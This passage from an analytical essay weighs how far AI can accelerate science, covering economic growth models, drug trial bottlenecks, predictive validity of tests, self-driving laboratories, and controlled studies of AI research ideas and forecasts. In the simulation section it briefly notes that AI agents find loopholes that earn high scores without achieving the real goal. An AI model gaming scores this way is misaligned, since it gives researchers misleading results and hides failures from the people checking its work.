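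Data on how much a laboratory's output rises when a single stage improves by, say, 10 percent could show which form fits a given field better. If stages multiply, output also rises by 10 percent, and each further 10 percent improvement has the same effect. In Benjamin Jones's model, output rises by 10 percent times the share of spending on the improved tasks, so about 3 percent for machines as a whole, and each further improvement adds less. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl call for studies that follow laboratories before and after they adopt AI, which could supply these numbers. Researchers would have to record failed tests as well as published results, because published results alone can't distinguish a better hit rate from a larger number of tests.

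The two models also differ on staffing. In Benjamin Jones's model, laboratories shift their spending towards people when the machines' part of research improves, whereas in the multiplying model a better hit rate shrinks the team. Agrawal and his co-authors cite a study by Cavalli (2024), which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. This fits Jones's model better, but it doesn't rule out the multiplying model, because laboratories might have expanded to take on projects that AlphaFold had made worthwhile.

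### The critics of weak links

The economist's case for slow acceleration has not persuaded many people who expect AI to advance quickly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He thinks the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but gives several reasons to doubt it as a forecast.

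One assumption in the model is that new ideas improve every kind of task at once, by fixed proportions. In reality, removing a bottleneck can be very profitable, so inventors should concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. But firms have always had reason to automate their most expensive work, and Jones and Tonetti assume that they did so first. The result was the historical pace of about 2 percent a year. This objection changes the forecast only if AI makes inventors better at removing bottlenecks, not just more eager to do it.

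Coey also points out that the model can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. He suggests adding "digital workers", who can do the same tasks as people and whose number grows with investment in AI. These workers fit Jones and Tonetti's framework, which already counts a digital worker doing a human task as automation. But they might raise the rate of automation far above anything in Jones and Tonetti's data, and then the model would predict rapid growth.

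Coey's doubts about the fixed parameters are harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, so doubling the stock of ideas cuts the number of new ideas from a given amount of research to a quarter. Coey thinks AI may make it easier for scientists to find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ. In the model, growth eventually explodes if a measure of feedback between ideas, automation and output exceeds 1. In the slower future that measure is 0.95, and raising only φ, from −2 to −1.8, would push it just past 1. The next few decades would still look much the same, because feedback builds up slowly this close to the threshold.

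Coey also points out that in both of the Joneses' models, either a person or a machine does each task, and a better machine doesn't make a person better at a human task. Jones and Tonetti defend their low estimate of human improvement by arguing that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate without one in 1950. Their simulations assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they say they chose "via introspection". But a scientist who interprets a result with an AI system's help may do it faster or better, even if the task remains hers. Economists could allow for this by splitting the task into smaller ones, some of which the AI does, but this works only when the parts can be separated, and the parts of interpreting a result often can't be.

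The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Charles Jones's framework but expects faster growth. In a July 2026 post, he predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He thinks AI will be better than people at every economically necessary task, including physical ones, by about 2030, and that the model's data, which end in various years between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the change. He argues that once no essential task depends on human labour, the elasticity no longer matters.

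He is right that we can learn little about recent AI from the data. His forecast for physical work is much more speculative. It depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade, and he supports it mainly by extrapolating from AI's progress on cognitive tasks. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused dementia patient through the night as examples of work that people will probably still do for decades.

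The claim about elasticity also goes too far. Removing human labour would eliminate the weak link that Jones and Tonetti model, but others would remain. Bayesian Investor himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Elasticity would still matter because it measures how easily other inputs can make up for a shortage of energy or land.

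Research has weak links of this kind that none of these models represents well. In Benjamin Jones's formula, a team can always get more out of a task by spending more on it. That is true of many laboratory tasks, since twice the money can buy twice as many microscopes or let a team run twice as many cultures at once, but it doesn't make each culture grow faster. If the second experiment depends on the result of the first, the team still has to wait.

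## Whether better-chosen experiments can relieve the slow stages

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI might relieve a slow stage of research by improving what goes into it. A team that has to wait for every experiment can still choose which experiments are worth the wait.

### Capacity, hit rate and delay

A laboratory's output follows a simple formula:

confirmed results per year = testing capacity × hit rate

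Testing capacity is the number of hypotheses the laboratory can put to a real test in a year. The table uses invented numbers.

| Change | Tests per year | Hit rate | Confirmed results per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| AI proposes 100 times as many hypotheses, no better chosen | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| AI doubles the hit rate | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Robots double the number of tests | 80 | 5% | 4 |
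| AI chooses perfectly | 40 | 100% | 40 |

Choosing experiments better can multiply output by at most 1 divided by the starting hit rate, which is a factor of 20 here. A laboratory whose tests already succeed half the time can at most double its output this way. AI that chooses experiments well can therefore help most where nearly all experiments fail.

Extra hypotheses are useful only if someone can pick out the better ones before testing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts that methods of ranking ideas will become very valuable. Mathematics needs such ranking less, because a program can check every candidate with little computation. In biomedicine, however, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, as *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out.

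Laboratories could check whether an AI system's ranking raises the hit rate. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggests testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones each time and comparing how often each group succeeds. Laboratories would also have to consider how much each success is worth, because they can raise their hit rate just by testing safe, obvious ideas.

A better hit rate in drug development doesn't shorten trials, but it can reduce the number of failures before a success. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. If AI makes the other four years instant, the drug still takes six years, so development is only 1.67 times as fast. If one drug in four succeeds, a company that can afford only one six-year programme at a time waits 24 years on average for a success. Raising the hit rate to one in two cuts the wait to 12 years. A company that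 can afford many programmes at once would wait about six years in both cases, so the higher hit rate would mainly save it money.

### How long drugs take and how often they fail

Real trials take longer than six years. ASPE, a research office in the US health department, gives an average of about 95 months for the clinical phase and 31 months for the non-clinical phase. Eliminating the non-clinical phase would make development only 1.3 times as fast. The clinical phase also accounts for 69 percent of research and development costs.

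Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage from 2014 to 2023:

| Stage | Main question | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large trial? | 55% |
| Regulatory review | Should doctors be able to prescribe it? | 92% |

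Multiplying the four shares gives 6.7 percent, or about one drug in 15. Perfect choices would produce about 15 times as many new drugs from the same number of Phase I trials. But most drugs that enter Phase I now drop out before Phase III, and if they all worked, companies would need far more Phase III trials to prove it. If places in Phase III trials are the limit, the relevant hit rate is 0.55 × 0.92, or about one half, and perfect choices could only double the number of new drugs.

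### Eroom's law

From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a total fall of roughly 99 percent. This trend is called Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists several tools besides computers that improved during this time. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

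Eroom's law is weaker support for the bottleneck argument than it seems. The cost of a new drug rose despite enormous improvements in calculating, making and screening compounds, but the law concerns money, not time, and other things were pushing costs up. Trials became more expensive, and each new drug had to improve on a growing number of existing ones. Nobody knows how much more a new drug would cost today without the better tools.

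### Why a test's validity can matter more than its speed

Scannell and Bosley suspect that many of the improvements were in the wrong thing. Researchers choose drug candidates by testing them on proteins, cells and animals, long before any drug reaches patients. The predictive validity of such a test is how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking a more definitive test would give, ultimately one in people. Scannell and Bosley measure it with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

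A simplified version of their model shows why validity matters so much. Suppose that a company screens N candidates and develops the one with the highest score. If both scores and true quality follow a bell curve, then on average

true quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × highest score among N candidates

The results below are in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates screened | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
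|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 1.54 | 1.93 |

With a validity of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the quality of the chosen one from 1.30 to 1.54. Raising validity to 0.5 without screening more candidates gives 1.62. When validity is only 0.1, the extra screening barely improves quality. Scannell and Bosley's full model gives similar results over a wide range of conditions, and they think most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in validity as experimental noise.

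One good test is better than several poor ones. In one of their examples, where a tenth of candidates are good enough, a single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a validity of 0.6, find one for every 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are bad.

They explain Eroom's law by arguing that the best tests fall out of use once they have led to cures. A drug that kills bacteria in a dish will often cure an infection, so researchers found many antibiotics this way. Drugs that help mice with symptoms like those of Alzheimer's disease have usually failed in people, so the disease remains uncured and researchers keep using the mice. As research moves towards diseases with poor tests, the average validity of the tests falls, which can cancel out huge gains in speed.

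This hypothesis is hard to test, because measuring validity properly would mean giving people many drugs that had failed in the laboratory. Some historical evidence does support it. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors discovered many important drugs by trying a small number of compounds on patients, which was slow but highly valid. Drug approvals also rose from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

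If they are right, Eroom's law weakens the delegation argument less than it first appears to. Computers and robots mostly let companies screen more candidates, whereas AI might help them choose better among those candidates, and even a small improvement in that choice could help more than a tenfold increase in speed. But AI trained on the results of a poor animal test will learn to predict what happens in the animals. To choose better drugs for people, it needs evidence about people, such as genetic data and the results of past trials, or it has to help scientists invent better tests.

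### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Trials are beginning to show whether AI chooses better molecules to test. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-generated molecules had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, the success rate was only about 40 percent.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports another explanation, from Bender and colleagues: most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

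Whether 40 percent is an improvement depends on the baseline. Several reviews call it historically normal, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a current industry average of 29 percent. The AI figure apparently comes from only ten trials. If ten ordinary drugs each had a 29 percent chance of success, four or more would succeed about a third of the time, so luck could easily explain the difference.

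More recent data show much the same pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares drug programmes at small companies with and without AI. Over the latest three years, the AI programmes passed Phase I 75 percent of the time, a much higher rate than the others, and did about as well as the others in Phase II. Too few had completed Phase III to compare.

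If Norstella's success rates for later phases also apply to these programmes, a Phase I success rate of 75 percent raises the overall chance of approval from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. That gain would disappear if Phase II trials were the bottleneck, because the extra drugs would only wait for trials. A high Phase I rate can also be misleading. The industry's rate was over 75 percent in 2006–08 and has since fallen below 40 percent. Norstella suggests this is partly because companies now stop disappointing drugs earlier.

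AI has shortened the work before trials in at least one prominent case. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to find a target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and design a drug for it, rentosertib, compared with the four to five years that *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives as typical. Rentosertib then did well in a Phase IIa trial, but the trial had only 71 patients. Other AI drugs have disappointed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) notes that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial, and *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 had limited efficacy.

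As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients by week 16, compared with 14 percent for an existing drug of the same kind. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered.

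None of this has sped up the industry as a whole. Roland reports that total development time rose in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer, partly due to slow enrolment, and companies left longer gaps between them.

### How much faster biomedical research could get

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate the possible acceleration for a whole project. They use the formula

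research time = compressible time / acceleration + non-compressible time

In their example, a three-year project takes 24 months of thinking and paperwork and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes that nobody can speed up.

| Thinking and paperwork | Compressible laboratory work | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 36 months | None |
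| 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 19.5 months | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as fast | Unchanged | 12.2 months | 3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 25 times as fast | 3.6 months | 10 times |

They consider the second row realistic with current AI. The last row assumes far more capable AI and robots, but 3 of the remaining 3.6 months are still spent waiting, so infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only from 10 times to 12.

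The factors of 25 and 100 come from favourable cases, such as a system that took 8 minutes to write the kind of encyclopedia article that takes an editor 10 to 40 hours. The factor of 100 also covers ethics approval and journal review, which Hebenstreit and colleagues count as cognitive work. In studies they cite, ethics approval averaged between 50 and 138 days, and the time from preprint to publication averaged 199 days. Reviewers spend only about six hours on each round, so most of this time is waiting. AI could cut it a hundredfold only if committees and journals changed how they work.

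The estimate may be too low in one respect, because it keeps the number of experiments fixed. If the three months of waiting are three one-month experiments in a row and AI makes two of them unnecessary, the total falls from 3.6 months to 1.6.

Of eight senior biomedical researchers who assessed the larger factors, seven thought them too high for running experiments, and seven thought them too high for generating hypotheses. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. One pointed out that a study of an effect three months after treatment has to last three months. The group was very small, and its members were judging AI that doesn't exist yet.

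### Amodei's forecast

Amodei forecasts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can run as millions of copies and can direct experiments through people or robots.

He argues that over half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests talent matters more than luck or large budgets. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could work on them in parallel.

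Amodei also lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, ethical limits and people's habits.
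- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing travels faster than light.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments. The first factor is the main reason he predicts a tenfold acceleration and doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because in the 1980s CRISPR was one of a great many bacterial curiosities, and it is easy only in hindsight to see that it was worth 25 years of attention. AI would have had to pick it out, or biologists would have had to test many others too. Amodei's case therefore depends on AI having a high success rate at picking out such discoveries, which his examples can't establish.

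Clinical trials are an even bigger problem for the medical part of the forecast. At the average of 95 months, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would finish them almost eight years later. Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb supports him:

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug (d = 0.2) needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one (d = 0.8) needs only 25. He thinks drugs could get through the whole process in about a year, and points out that regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines in nine months.

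A trial with fewer patients still has to follow each one for long enough to measure the drug's effects, and rare side effects don't become easier to find when a drug works well. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly partly because the virus was infecting so many people. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing would need a faster way to measure success.

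Tomašev and colleagues add that trials depend on a limited supply of volunteers. They say AI could make the shortage worse by designing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, which would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit from.

Blekhman's objection is an application of Amdahl's law. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up only 5 percent of a project, speeding them up can save no more than 5 percent. This is a good argument against expecting much from AI that only reads and proposes hypotheses, but a weaker one against Amodei, who expects AI to direct the other 95 percent of the work and reduce the number of failed experiments.

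Blekhman's best example is the start-up Capable, which announced that it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. AI drug design was only one of the platform's six parts.

### Self-driving laboratories

Like the robot scientists Adam and Eve, self-driving laboratories carry out the experiments they choose, so they can increase testing capacity as well as the hit rate. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected measurements of how much time automated laboratories save:

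| Task | Conventional time | Automated time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 20 compounds that target nerves | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 times |
| Engineering a protein | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 times |
| Running 688 chemical experiments | About 344 days | 8 days | About 40 times |

The last laboratory handled 16 samples at once. It was faster mostly because it worked in parallel and around the clock, since the chemical reactions were no faster. This raises the number of tests per year but does much less to shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last. The protein project's six months included shipping delays. The researchers thought that better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

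Automated laboratories are also expensive and hard to repair from a distance, and they suit repetitive work better than research that often changes direction. At the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, Gerbrand Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. If a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed. Even so, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory now works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

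In 2023, the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials. They did not think the lab's automated analysis of X-ray patterns was reliable enough to identify the products. They also argued that the predictions gave each element its own place in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share places at random. By their account, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

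*Nature* later published a correction. The robots had mixed and baked the powders, and the dispute was mainly about interpreting and checking the results. In terms of the formula, the A-Lab had a very high testing capacity, but the critics thought its rate of confirmed new materials was zero. A laboratory that works 100 times as fast as a person also produces results 100 times as fast, and someone has to check them. Better analysis software could do much of this checking, but only after people have established that they can trust it.

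### Simulation in place of experiment

A good enough simulation would remove the wait for an experiment. Scientists already use simulations to study how drugs bind to proteins and to predict which battery materials will be stable, and AI agents can write and run them quickly. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter hypotheses before an experiment, but not to replace the experiment, because most simulations only roughly approximate reality.

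Scannell and Bosley's model includes a formula for what a filter achieves:

odds after the filter = odds before × (share of good candidates passed / share of bad candidates passed)

Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, and a simulation passes 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Testing only the candidates that pass raises the hit rate from 1 percent to about 7.5 percent, so a laboratory gets about 7.5 times as many successes from the same number of tests. If the simulation passes half of the bad candidates instead, the hit rate rises only to 1.6 percent.

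Searching through more candidates can also magnify a simulation's errors. If a simulation has a validity of 0.5, the best of 10,000 candidates will score about 3.85 standard deviations above average in the simulation, but its true quality will be only 1.93 above. Half of its apparent advantage is error, because the search favours candidates whose simulated scores are too high. AI agents are especially likely to have this problem because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, they are good at finding loopholes that earn a high score without achieving the real goal.

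Simulations work best where scientists know the underlying laws and can calculate their consequences, which is much more often true in physics than in biology. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* describes the hope for a "virtual cell", a model accurate enough for biologists to run experiments on it instead of on living cells. Early versions predict how the RNA molecules in a cell will change from one moment to the next. Biologists would need far more measurements of real cells to build a much better model, so developing it would require a great many experiments for some years.

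## Controlled experiments on ideas, predictions and laboratory work

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI does the work that computers left to scientists. Some give the same task to AI systems and specialists, while others compare people who use AI with people who don't.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from experts in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) with ideas from a language-model system. The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Seventy-nine experts then scored ideas without knowing where they came from. On average, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

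These reviewers had read only descriptions of the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from the AI system and 19 from experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts scored blind.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
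|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could easily be luck. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas looked better than they were, but weak evidence that they were worse than the experts' ideas. Scores before and after testing were only weakly related in most cases, so experts are not very good at judging untested ideas.

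The system's method may be part of the reason, because searching through thousands of ideas tends to select overrated ones, as it does with simulated drugs. The study also covers only one field and one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A newer approach compares AI proposals with the research scientists went on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They collected more than 90,000 proposals and measured their overlap with papers from 2026. By this measure, which gives more weight to rarer similarities, a typical 2026 paper shared 11 to 14 percent of its idea with similar papers from the same year. The AI proposals overlapped only 18 percent as much. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but seldom proposed the same methods. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct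 Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. AI systems fully recovered 24 percent of the checklist items about a paper's research problem, but only 5 percent of those about the gap it filled, its motivation or its method.

An AI system with better ideas than the whole field would also score badly on such a test. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals blind, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This suggests that those proposals were weak rather than ahead of their time, although the experts were again judging untested ideas. The comparison also favours people, because many of the 2026 papers must have come from projects already under way in 2025. Several of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap.

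Most scientists who use AI for ideas work with it rather than delegating the task to it. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from 35 student teams, about half of which worked with AI. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality, and a week of revision helped both groups. This is weak evidence, because teams with and without AI tackled the same research question in only one of 20 cases. The more useful result is that the language model GPT-4.1, when it scored the proposals, favoured the AI-assisted ones, although human reviewers had not. A laboratory that used a similar model to choose among hypotheses might favour those from AI for reasons unrelated to their quality.

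### Theories, variety and changes of mind

Bisht and colleagues found that different AI models propose similar hypotheses, but they had no human figures for comparison. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) includes that comparison, and found that ideas from AI covered a range 7.5 percent narrower than human papers in the same research areas. Using several different models closed only part of the gap.

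Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, found a much larger difference. They gave 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students the same social science puzzle. Participants had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the share of women among its authors, are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality, and write a theory explaining why. On a measure of difference in meaning, two human explanations were on average 2.2 times as far apart as two AI explanations. The gap may be larger here because everyone answered the same question, whereas the ideas in the other study started from many different papers.

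The table shows how well the predictions matched the patterns in the data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| What participants predicted | Average AI model | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Single features, racial inequality | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Single features, gender inequality | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Pairs of features, racial inequality | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Pairs of features, gender inequality | About 0 | About 0 |

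Individual models therefore did at least as well as individual people. But when Li and colleagues combined the predictions about single features and racial inequality, the human group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.48. People made more varied mistakes, and these partly cancelled out. A field that relied on a few similar models would lose some of the benefit of combining predictions.

Raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI theories, which were longer and involved more causes. More elaborate theories got higher marks but did not predict the data any better. As with the research ideas, judges seem to have rewarded something other than correctness.

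Participants then saw the real results and could revise their theories. The models revised theirs more than people did, but by about the same amount whether their predictions had been good or bad, while people made larger changes when they had been more wrong. The models' behavior differs from that of the agents that ignored evidence in Ríos-García and colleagues' evaluation, and it suggests that the weakness may be in judging when to revise, not simply a reluctance to revise. Li and colleagues' study covered only one topic, on which 17 of the 73 people had published, so the result may not apply to specialists working on their own problems.

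### Predicting the results of experiments

If AI could reliably predict an experiment's result, scientists could skip the experiment, and even slow tests would stop being a bottleneck. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result. Language models and neuroscientists were shown two versions of a study's summary, one of them with altered results. The models picked the real version 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 percent. But random guessing would be right half the time, and choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result from scratch.

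*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of the questions required a number or an explanation. Models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent.

More importantly, the experts knew when they could trust their own predictions. They were right about 5 percent of the time when they thought an outcome was unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. A laboratory could therefore consider skipping the experiments that experts call predictable, but the models' ratings would not help it choose which ones to skip.

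Models do better in social science. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested newer models on results released after the models' training data ended. The models read the plan of each study, usually a randomised trial, and forecast its effects. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, while predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082.

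When most effects are small, even a rule that always predicts no effect makes small errors, so it is a useful baseline for the forecasts. Where the data allow a correction for sampling noise, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.0145, 62 percent lower than the rule's 0.0383. Unlike the models in *SciPredict*, these models also gave wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict. Vivalt did not include human forecasters, so the study cannot show that AI beats specialists, but it raises the question of how much economists learn from trials whose results are this predictable.

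In AI research, language models can already help decide which experiments to run. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and then tested the changes. Five models predicted the results in advance. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). The square root of R² is the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is the same quantity as Scannell and Bosley's predictive validity:

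ρ = √0.49 = 0.7

If outcomes follow a bell curve, a team that runs only the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest will get about 70 percent of the gain that the best idea offers over the average one. That would be a very good filter by the standards of drug discovery. But Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. All the models also underestimated large changes, which matter most to a researcher looking for a breakthrough. However, the models showed no bias towards their own ideas, whereas GPT-4.1 preferred AI-assisted proposals.

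### Choosing which experiments to run

Running a series of experiments takes more than predicting one result, because each result should influence the choice of the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from the ability to write code. An AI model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The eight tasks came from AI research and included choosing training data and training a small language model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip.

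At least two of 24 experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

for reaching the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. A multiplier of 2 is as useful as doubling the laboratory's testing capacity, and here it comes purely from choosing and interpreting experiments better. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

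This is the most direct evidence that AI can relieve a slow stage without speeding up the experiments. However, the conditions suited AI, because people had already chosen the problem and a quick, accurate score, which biologists seldom have, showed whether each change had helped. The strongest experts were also better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. They began by measuring how much results varied by chance, whereas the model rarely repeated an experiment to check.

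The models also succeeded without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

Models do much worse when the data contain no clue about where to look. In Cang's test, described earlier, they had to discover an equation with a narrow hidden peak. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the correct equation in 7 of 32 trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. In a larger set of trials, Sonnet 5.5 solved 9 of the 11 in which it got a strong reading from the peak by the ninth of 12 rounds, but none of the 8 in which that reading came later, because it had too few experiments left to work out the peak's shape. In a real laboratory, where each round might take a month, searching in the wrong places for that long would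 waste many months.

### Physics calculations and the old role of computers

AI's most impressive result in these comparisons is on work that resembles what computers have always done. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right area would need about a day or less for a typical one, and experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web search, both models got 46, so they seem to have memorised much of the literature.

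In several cases, Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong, then found that the mistake was in the expert's solution. Each agent attempted the full set only once in each setting, so small differences between scores mean little. But such small differences could hardly change the conclusion that the best models can now do this kind of calculation about as well as a specialist.

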